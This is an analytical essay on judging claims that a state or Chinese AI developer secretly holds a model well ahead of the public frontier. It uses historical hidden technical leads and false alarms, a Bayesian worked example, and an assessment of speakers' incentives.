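Governments and companies have hidden technical leads before, sometimes for decades, and people have also raised the alarm about foreign leads that didn't exist. Both kinds of case help in judging whether a Chinese developer could be hiding a model 10 to 15 months ahead of the public ones. The secrecy can last much longer than the lead itself, because a country can go on hiding that it was first after everyone else has caught up.

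### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, wrote a paper suggesting a way around this. The recipient would hand out a public key that anyone could use to encrypt a message, and keep a separate private key for decrypting it. GCHQ's director released a facsimile of the paper 46 years later in a speech, *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016).

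Ellis didn't know how to build such a system. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, worked out a method in 1973. He recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he did most of it in one evening at home. His private key was a pair of large prime numbers and his public key was their product, which is easy to compute but very hard to split back into the two primes. GCHQ shared the method with allied agencies but kept it secret from everyone else.

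American academics published the general idea in 1976 and Cocks's method in 1977, without knowing about GCHQ's work. Britain's lead had therefore lasted about six years on the idea and four on a working method, but GCHQ kept quiet for 24 years after Cocks's discovery. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, dates the disclosure to December 1, 1997. The accounts agree that the secret lasted until 1997, but they differ on credit. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 method, while the engineering society IEEE credits Cocks and Williamson with showing how to do it, on plaques quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography*.

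GCHQ gave up very little by keeping Cocks's method secret. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1973, and the method would have needed special hardware and still been slow, so the agency decided not to use it. Rumors circulated for years, and academics would ask Cocks about them. GCHQ declassified the work because he was due to give a talk on a newer result and the audience was bound to ask whether he had helped invent the field.

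An American secret from the same years was more useful and gave a longer lead. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became the US standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and his colleagues on the team had known by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, as it is now called, a powerful way to attack such ciphers.

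The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the same secret key into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can then predict how the difference will probably change over the cipher's 16 rounds. If the final difference matches a prediction more often than it would by chance, the attacker can start working out parts of the key.

IBM's team designed DES to make those predictions nearly useless. Each time a difference goes through one of the cipher's lookup tables, the most likely outcome has at most a one-in-four chance. An attacker has to predict 12 rounds, in which a difference goes through about 19 tables, so the best prediction succeeds at most about once in 4<sup>19</sup> (about 275 billion) tries. Even the best published attack needed more than 10<sup>14</sup> messages encrypted with the victim's own key, which made it impractical.

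The team kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. They concluded that explaining the design would reveal the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and weaken America's lead in cryptography. Coppersmith warns that he has strong opinions about DES, but his account is firsthand, and this is a very clear case of a country deliberately hiding its lead.

Outsiders ended the lead by rediscovering the method piece by piece. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, describes an attack that could break DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a PC, and 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. The lead had lasted about 16 years, and perhaps longer for the NSA, since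 Coppersmith gives a date only for IBM's knowledge.

The government published the DES lookup tables in full but never the reasons for choosing them. That omission was a public clue to a secret, but many people wrongly suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness, when IBM was hiding a strength. Flerov, by contrast, had interpreted the silence of Western physicists correctly in 1942.

### China's hardware secrets

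Chinese institutions have kept quiet about three pieces of hardware since 2021, and only one of them put China ahead of everyone else.

The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on the Linpack benchmark, but it includes only machines whose operators submit results. In March 2021, two Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, reportedly reached exascale, or 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The first exascale machine on the list was the American Frontier, in May 2022. If the reports are right, China led for about 14 months without officially claiming the lead.

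Word of the results got out almost at once. The Next Platform, a trade publication on supercomputing, heard about them in April 2021 from a contact at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the world wouldn't recognize so much engineering work. It didn't confirm and publish them until late October. In November a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's top award, for a simulation on what Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua researchers awarded 2021 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* calls "a New Sunway Supercomputer", so the machine's builders were hiding its score but not its existence. The scores still come from anonymous sources. In the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Jack Dongarra, co-founder of the TOP500, says the machines' performance "remains a mystery".

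The most likely motive was fear of American sanctions. The US government put the centers and chip suppliers behind both machines on a trade blacklist in April 2021, a month after the tests. Dongarra said Chinese researchers told him they had no permission to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Other experts told The Next Platform that China may not have wanted to take first place and lose it to Frontier a few months later. Chinese operators may have started holding back results before the 2021 sanctions. DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* repeats a report that they submitted two machines in 2019, either of which would have ranked first, and then withdrew them.

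In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place on the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, over 20% faster than the best American machine. According to Soha's *Siêu máy tính Trung Quốc LineShine vượt Mỹ giành ngôi nhanh nhất*, a Vietnamese news report, Dongarra said that LineShine's builders had used no state money and so thought they were free to submit it. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in November, so the machines from 2021 are still missing from the list.

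The chipmaker SMIC kept a manufacturing process secret for about a year. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, examined a Bitcoin-mining chip called MinerVa. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC had apparently made the chip with 7-nanometer technology, despite sanctions on the most advanced equipment, and its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* later confirmed this. The chips had been shipping since July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*.

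It was a modest secret. TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, had started mass production at 7 nanometers in 2018, and TechInsights thought SMIC's process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. The MinerVa chip also didn't show that SMIC could make the dense memory that a full 7-nanometer process includes. Outsiders had missed the date of the product, but Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, called the discovery "fully expected" by informed people in the industry. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* also reports that SMIC had been working on the technology for a long time.

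The largest of the three projects is a machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

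The secrecy was elaborate. Some recruits got identity cards in false names, which they had to use at work. Huawei, which coordinates the effort, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing, and staff on the more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. Middlemen sometimes hid who was buying the parts. Reuters published the story about ten months after the prototype was finished, relying mainly on two people who knew about the project.

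The project had also left public traces. A team led by ASML's former head of light sources had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state institute working on the optics had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML staff since at least 2020. Even so, in April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about mass production, since Reuters reported in 2026 that the machine was years away from it, but he seems not to have known that a prototype already existed.

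### Alarms about leads that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. A US National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that one factory had produced 250 missiles in a year, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

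The figures of 100 and 500 described what Soviet industry could build, but the Soviet leadership had ordered very few missiles because its first ICBM was clumsy and expensive. American spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, settled the question. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy planes, but for years he couldn't cite them without admitting to the flights.

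An analyst can make the same mistake with chips by assuming that someone has done the largest training run a data center could support.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a false alarm about a fully public plan. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year program to build computers that would reason by logic, far faster than any existing machine. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so the plan looked credible. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that they could lose the computer industry. The United States and Britain soon started large programs of their own.

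Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. Its researchers had built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers had improved so fast that special logic hardware offered little advantage, and few people wanted the software even when the ministry gave it away. People had treated the government's ambition, and its success in another industry, as evidence of what the project would achieve.

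DeepSeek's R1 was a real achievement, and many people mistook their surprise at it for evidence of secrecy. DeepSeek released the model on January 20, 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But the company had been publishing its progress for a year. In February 2024 it described the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. In May its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. On November 20 it put a preview of R1 on its website, where anyone could try it. The preview's mathematics scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview. In December it released V3, the model underneath R1, with a long technical report.

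Anyone who had read DeepSeek's earlier releases would have expected something like R1 by early 2025. When a foreign model seems to appear without warning, it is therefore useful to check what its developer published in the previous twelve months.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What people hid or feared | Period | What ended it | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, Britain | A cipher that needs no shared key | Hidden 1973–1997 | GCHQ declassified it | About 4 years |
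| Differential cryptanalysis, United States | A way to attack ciphers | Hidden 1974–1990 | Academics rediscovered it | About 16 years |
| Exascale computers, China | Test scores of two machines | Hidden March–October 2021 | Insiders talked | About 14 months |
| 7-nanometer chips, China | A manufacturing process | Hidden July 2021–July 2022 | A company took a chip apart | None; about 3 years behind |
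| EUV prototype, China | A working test machine | Hidden early 2025–December 2025 | Insiders talked | None; ASML had a prototype in 2001 |
| Missile gap, Soviet Union | Hundreds of ICBMs | Feared 1957–1961 | Satellite photographs | None; the United States was ahead |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | Computers that reason by logic | Feared 1982–1992 | The project's own results | None |
| DeepSeek R1, China | Nothing; the signals were public | Not hidden | Not applicable | None; 1 to 4 months behind |

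The periods for hardware are counted from the first working version. Counting from the start of the work would make some of them much longer. The Shenzhen prototype, for example, came out of a six-year government program, so the state had kept parts of it quiet for much longer than ten months.

SMIC and the Shenzhen team both hid how fast China was catching up. These two cases make it easier to believe that a country is closer to the leader than it looks, but they are weaker evidence that it is secretly ahead. The exascale machines are the only Chinese case of a real hidden lead, and a foreign journalist heard about them within about a month.

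### What makes a lead easy to hide

The two secret leads that lasted for years were ideas. A handful of people at GCHQ knew about public-key cryptography, and Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, himself included, plus some consultants. Neither group needed a building full of equipment. The hardware secrets all came out within about a year of the first working version.

GCHQ also sold no product that outsiders could examine, whereas SMIC lost its secret because a customer's chip was on the market. IBM's cipher was public, but the reasoning behind it was hidden.

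Government cryptographers also had few competitors. Hardly anyone outside government was looking for what Cocks found in 1973. Once academics took up the subject, they caught up with GCHQ within a few years, though differential cryptanalysis took them longer.

A large staff makes a secret harder to keep, but not impossible. Thousands of engineers worked on China's lithography effort, and the Shenzhen prototype still surprised outsiders. I suspect secrecy was easier because they were copying an existing machine, so managers could give each team one component without explaining the whole. A developer trying to pass every American lab would have no finished model to copy, so dividing the work this way would probably be harder.

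Sanctions give Chinese organizations a reason for secrecy that GCHQ didn't have. If a success abroad leads Washington to cut off a supplier, even people who would love the recognition have good reason to keep quiet. Chinese AI companies have the same problem now, especially if they rent American chips abroad. But so far this seems to have made them secretive about their chips rather than their models, which they need to show to customers.

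### How far frontier AI fits the pattern

A new training method can be kept secret in much the same way as a discovery in cryptography. Only a few people need to know it, it takes up no physical space, and a company can sell a model without explaining how it was trained, just as IBM's team could publish a cipher without mentioning the attack it was built to resist. But rival labs are looking for the same methods, so a 16-year lead in AI is hard to imagine.

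A trained frontier model is closer to the hardware cases, because hundreds of people usually work on one and training it takes a lot of power. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, about as much as a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100 chips, yet nobody outside China seems to have put it on a public ranking before its owner submitted it. So a machine of that size can escape general notice, although specialists had long believed that China had computers that would top the rankings.

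LineShine also shows that counts of AI chips can miss some computing power, because it has no graphics chips. On a test that resembles the arithmetic of AI training, it reached 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, less than half the speed of the best American supercomputer. At that speed, it would do about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. Real training would complete far fewer operations in that time, but even a fraction of that total could exceed the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training.

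Frontier AI differs most from the pattern of past secrets in its commercial incentives. GCHQ gave up almost nothing by keeping quiet, whereas an AI company that hides its best model loses sales, and in China it loses them to several close rivals. A state project wouldn't lose sales, and it wouldn't have customers whose copies of the product outsiders could test, so it could avoid being exposed the way SMIC was.

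### What the record leaves out

The record of past secrets is biased toward those that were kept only briefly, because it leaves out the ones that haven't come out. Suppose every secret has a 10% chance of coming out each year, so that secrets last ten years on average. After five years, only 41% will have come out, and those will have lasted an average of 2.8 years. An analyst who averaged the known cases would think that secrets last less than a third as long as they do.

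This matters most for China, since all three hardware cases date from 2021 or later. Any Chinese secrets from 2021 that are still being kept can't appear in the table. Britain and the United States have also had decades to release old documents and let retired staff talk, which may be why the two longest secrets are theirs.

People remember the secret discovery of public-key cryptography because the internet later made the technique indispensable. Agencies have presumably hidden many other discoveries that turned out to be useless, or that outsiders made within a month, and these get little attention. So the leads people remember are probably more important than the typical hidden lead, even if the record makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

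The record of false alarms is also incomplete. The missile gap is in the history books because it helped to decide an election and a military budget, but most rumors of a foreign breakthrough fade, and no one records that they were wrong. The table has five real secrets and three false alarms, but this doesn't mean that such claims are right five times out of eight. I chose the cases because each is instructive, and a different choice would have given a different ratio.

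## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Months on a capability index, counts of chips and a chief executive's remarks don't add up by themselves. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining them. In plain words, start with how likely the claim seemed before the new evidence. Then ask how much more often that evidence would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false, and adjust accordingly. With H for the claim and E for the evidence,

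P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the claim is true before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

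### A secret state model, worked through

Suppose the claim is that a state secretly has models well ahead of the public frontier. A checkable version is that on December 1, 2026, the Chinese state had a general-purpose model at least six months ahead of the best released model from any country. The evidence is that the public has seen no sign of such a model, where a sign means an unexplained data center of the right size, several leading researchers disappearing at once, or a detailed leak.

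Suppose the prior probability of a secret project is 5%, and a real project would have a 30% chance of leaving no public sign. If there is no project, suppose the chance of no sign is 95%, because an innocent factory sometimes looks suspicious. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

In 10,000 hypothetical worlds, the project exists in 500, and in 150 of those it leaves no sign. Of the 9,500 worlds without a project, 9,025 show no sign. An observer who sees no sign is therefore in one of 9,175 worlds, of which 150 contain the project, so the posterior probability that the project exists is 1.6%. If the project had an 80% chance of leaving no sign, that probability would be 400 out of 9,425, or 4.2%.

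| Prior | Real project stays unseen | No sign if no project | Posterior after no sign | Posterior after a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 95% | 1.6% | 42% |
| 5% | 80% | 95% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 1% | 30% | 95% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 20% | 30% | 95% | 7.3% | 78% |
| 5% | 30% | 80% | 1.9% | 16% |

The prior matters most. Raising it from 1% to 20% multiplies the posterior by more than 20, and sensible people could differ by that much. Raising the chance that a secret project would stay unseen from 30% to 80% multiplies the posterior by only 2.6. Even if the project were certain to stay unseen, the posterior would be 5.2%, close to the prior. People who argue about satellite evidence may therefore be disagreeing about the prior.

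The 95% chance of finding no sign if there is no project has little effect on the judgement until a sign turns up, and then it matters a lot. Anyone who counts every blog post about a secret Chinese project as a sign should put that figure near zero, because such posts would appear whether or not a project existed and so are almost no evidence of one.

An 80% chance of staying unseen is reasonable for a project inside a busy commercial data center, or one underground with its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100 chips need. But construction and repairs can reveal a site even if it is invisible once finished, as Teague and colleagues expect for data centers on the seabed. *Additional Research for Plan A* reports that many on the team that modeled covert AI projects had different intuitions, and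 that the team still had "substantial uncertainty". It therefore makes sense to report a range, here roughly 2% to 4%, and to show how it changes under other priors.

The claim that a Chinese developer was three months ahead of every American company on September 1, 2026, counting unreleased models, deserves a lower prior. The hidden model would have to be 10 to 15 months ahead of anything on sale in China. If the prior is 2%, the absence of signs lowers the probability to 0.6%, or to 1.7% if the project is good at hiding.

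### Evidence that comes from one place

An analyst can apply Bayes' rule to one piece of evidence at a time, but can simply multiply the effects only if the pieces are independent. China Daily and Mint are not independent sources for the 3% gap, because both took it from the same Bloomberg Intelligence report on LiveBench, where only three of the 15 ranked models are Chinese.

Suppose a reader starts out 10% sure that the gap has closed, and thinks a report saying so is three times as likely if it has closed as if it hasn't. One report should raise the reader's confidence to 25%. Three headlines about that report, if counted as three independent reports, would raise it to 75%.

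Careful estimates can overlap in the same way. Epoch AI's estimated lags of seven months for China and four months for open-weight models come from the same index. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's seven, so it provides new evidence only about the extra two months. CAISI ran its own tests, so its estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro is largely independent.

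Analysts can also double-count the absence of signs. If they treated satellites, staff departures and chip records as three independent searches, each with the 30% and 95% used above, the posterior would fall from 1.6% to 0.17%. But a state careful enough to hide its chips would probably also keep its researchers on company payrolls, so the searches would tend to fail together. The 30% should therefore cover all three at once. Similarly, an analyst who set a low prior because China is short of chips can't count the shortage again as evidence.

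### Who is making the claim

A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. It helps to know what information the speaker has, how accurate their earlier statements were, and what they gain from being believed. David Sacks, in the table, was President Trump's adviser on AI, and Zhang Yaqin is the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

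| Speaker | American lead | Can see | Gains if believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Anthropic's unreleased models | Support for export controls and for slowing down |
| Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Government briefings, while in office | Lighter regulation |
| Zhang, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Chinese research circles | Prestige for Chinese AI |
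| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Released models | A name for accuracy |
| CAISI, April 2026 tests | About 8 months, for one model | Released models | Approval from its political superiors |

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Associated Press report, Amodei said American companies are *rarely more than* six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The figure is easy to misquote because it is a ceiling, and it doesn't conflict with an average of seven months. He was explaining why a six-week training delay is a real sacrifice, and a short lead supports that point. A short lead also strengthens the case for the three export-control bills he supports, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes. But a long lead would have helped his argument that American companies have room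 to slow down. Since he had reasons to claim either a short or a long lead, and his ceiling fits the evaluators' results, there is little reason to reject it.

Amodei's critics have a point about access to information. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma, partly because it appeals to knowledge that outsiders can't share. The complaint is strongest where Amodei talks about Chinese companies, since he can't see inside them either. Experts quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, say that warnings like his raise an AI company's valuation. They may be right, but a commercial motive doesn't make a figure wrong.

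Readers can also mistake a forecast for a measurement. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that the United States could open a lead of 12 to 24 months if it and its allies acted quickly, according to Thanh Niên's *Anthropic cho rằng Mỹ có thể dẫn trước Trung Quốc 2 năm*, a Vietnamese news report. Someone who remembers only the number may think the lead is already that long.

Sacks has a longer record. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, he put the US lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. That was fair, or slightly long, for a model one to four months behind. *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025) reports that he gave the same range in June 2025. The White House later explained that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6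 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later he put the lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. His numbers are reasonable, but his conclusion doesn't seem to depend on them, since he argued against regulation on both June occasions even though his estimate had changed.

Other American officials give no number. In a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", a claim that would be hard to disprove.

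Zhang told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Epoch AI's longest gap since 2023 is 14 months, so his estimate is almost certainly too high, which makes China's catching up look faster than it was. The same article is more useful where it goes against its publisher's interest. In it, Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, says Chinese models are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. Zhang Chi, a Peking University researcher who used to work at ByteDance, says China is falling further behind, according to Thanh Niên. Such admissions deserve extra weight, though a researcher who wants more chips has a reason to sound pessimistic.

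Epoch AI and CAISI have the best evidence on the public gap. They have no special access to hidden models, so their authority doesn't extend to claims about those models.

### Does fear of a hidden advantage outrun the evidence?

Qian examines six popular beliefs that she calls the "but China" bundle because people use them to answer any proposal to regulate American AI. Three concern the talent, electricity and data that go into AI. The other three concern what happens once a model exists, namely sales, the use of open-weight models, and adoption across the economy. She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

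Data is a good example. Qian argues that China's surveillance system and closed internet give its AI developers less of a secret advantage than they seem to. She points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another, so developers in both countries pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Pretraining is also becoming less important. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that it will take only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in late 2026. Later training needs specialized data, and China's industry for producing it is at a very early stage.

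More broadly, she argues that measurement can't settle a dispute about anxiety. People in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead before it slows down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

The best case against her starts with the fact that the evidence for the Chinese lag comes from released models, and Beijing may be about to change what companies release. In July 2026 Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reported talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about export controls that could affect the release of model weights. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote about a Chinese move covering the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes scenarios ranging from letting companies carry on as they are to full nationalization.

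Such rules could make the public gap badly misleading. Suppose the internal gap is nine months and the public gap is seven. If Beijing's rules added six months to the Chinese delay, the public gap would eventually grow to 13 months without any change in the internal gap. Outsiders might attribute the increase to the crackdown on distillation, and China would look four months further behind than it was.

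Theft is another route to a hidden lead. Situational Awareness's *The Free World Must Prevail* argued in 2024 that China had "a clear path to being competitive" unless American companies drastically improved their security. Beijing could also pool its companies' chips in one project, which AI Futures Project gives as a reason to take the possibility seriously. Neither route is evidence that a hidden lead exists today, but both are reasons to set the prior above zero.

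A 2% chance of something disastrous can justify spending money to look for it. That is consistent with Qian's argument, because people can pay for better detection without acting as if the hidden model were real. On present evidence, she is right that the fear goes well beyond what anyone has shown. Her case will weaken if Chinese companies start holding back their best models for many months.

### The procedure

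1. Write down who is ahead of whom, in what, by how many months and on what date. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks how long the lead will last and whether it works outside a benchmark. The common error is to offer evidence about chips, robots or adoption as evidence about models.
2. Measure the public gap in months, using held-out tests that one evaluator ran on both countries' models. Don't accept a percentage instead.
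3. Add the leader's release delay and subtract the follower's. People often count one country's unreleased models and forget the other's, or mix a backward-looking gap with a forward-looking delay.
4. Check whether the developer could have had enough chips. A data center big enough for a training run doesn't prove that the run happened, and better methods can make a small one sufficient.
5. List the signs a real project would leave and who was in a position to see them. Finding nothing means little if nobody well placed was looking.
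6. Set the prior from past secrets and false alarms before looking at the new evidence. Famous cases are a biased sample, and it is tempting to adjust the prior afterward to get a preferred answer.
7. Group the evidence by where it came from, and count each group once. Follow every number back to whoever measured it.
8. Ask what each speaker can see, how their past statements turned out and what they gain. Give extra weight to admissions that hurt the speaker, but don't dismiss a figure only because it helps them.
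9. Work out the posterior, then repeat the calculation with different values for the input you trust least. Report a range and a date, since a figure like 1.6% looks far more exact than its inputs.

### A year ahead internally

People who say American companies are a year ahead internally rarely say what the companies are ahead of. If they mean Chinese developers, the backward-looking internal gap would have to be at least 12 months, near the top of the 5–13 month range. The chance of a gap that large is about 3% if the public gap is exactly seven months and every release delay in the assumed ranges is equally likely. It rises to about 8% if the public gap could be anywhere from five to nine months.

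The forward-looking version is much more plausible. On scaling01's July figures, the gap was 11 to 12.4 months, minus any Chinese delay. American companies have since built stronger models. Roughly even odds seem fair.

If they mean a year ahead of the companies' own products, the claim requires a longer delay than any in the record, even o1's loosely dated ten months. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses why a company might want that much secrecy, for instance if AI systems doing AI research produced extremely powerful successors within a few months. It also covers the obstacles. The company might need customers' interactions for training, foreign spies would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as more people know.

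Leaks have already happened, but Mills's sources gave no figure in months. A hidden lead of a year would also require a rival to hold back, since Amodei says American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Safety worries have recently led several of them to hold back at once. A hidden lead of several months is well supported, but one of a full year is unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten.

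### Ten years ahead

The claim that governments are ten years ahead fails for general-purpose models. By IFP's conversion, ten years is 37 doublings, or about 130 billion times as much effective compute. The conversion is unreliable over so long a period, but even if that figure were a million times too high, a lead that large would still be impossible. A steady ten-year lead would also mean that in 2016, before Google published the transformer, some government already had a model as good as today's best public ones.

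Governments don't act as if they secretly had far better models. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find and "weaponize" software flaws, according to The Korea Times. In the US, NSA officials fought to keep Mythos. If having a far better model would make such behavior even 25 times less likely, a generous prior of 1% that a government has one falls to 0.04%.

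A ten-year lead in one narrow technique is possible. American cryptographers kept a method of attacking ciphers secret for about 16 years. So a claim about codebreaking or radar needs its own prior and list of signs to look for.
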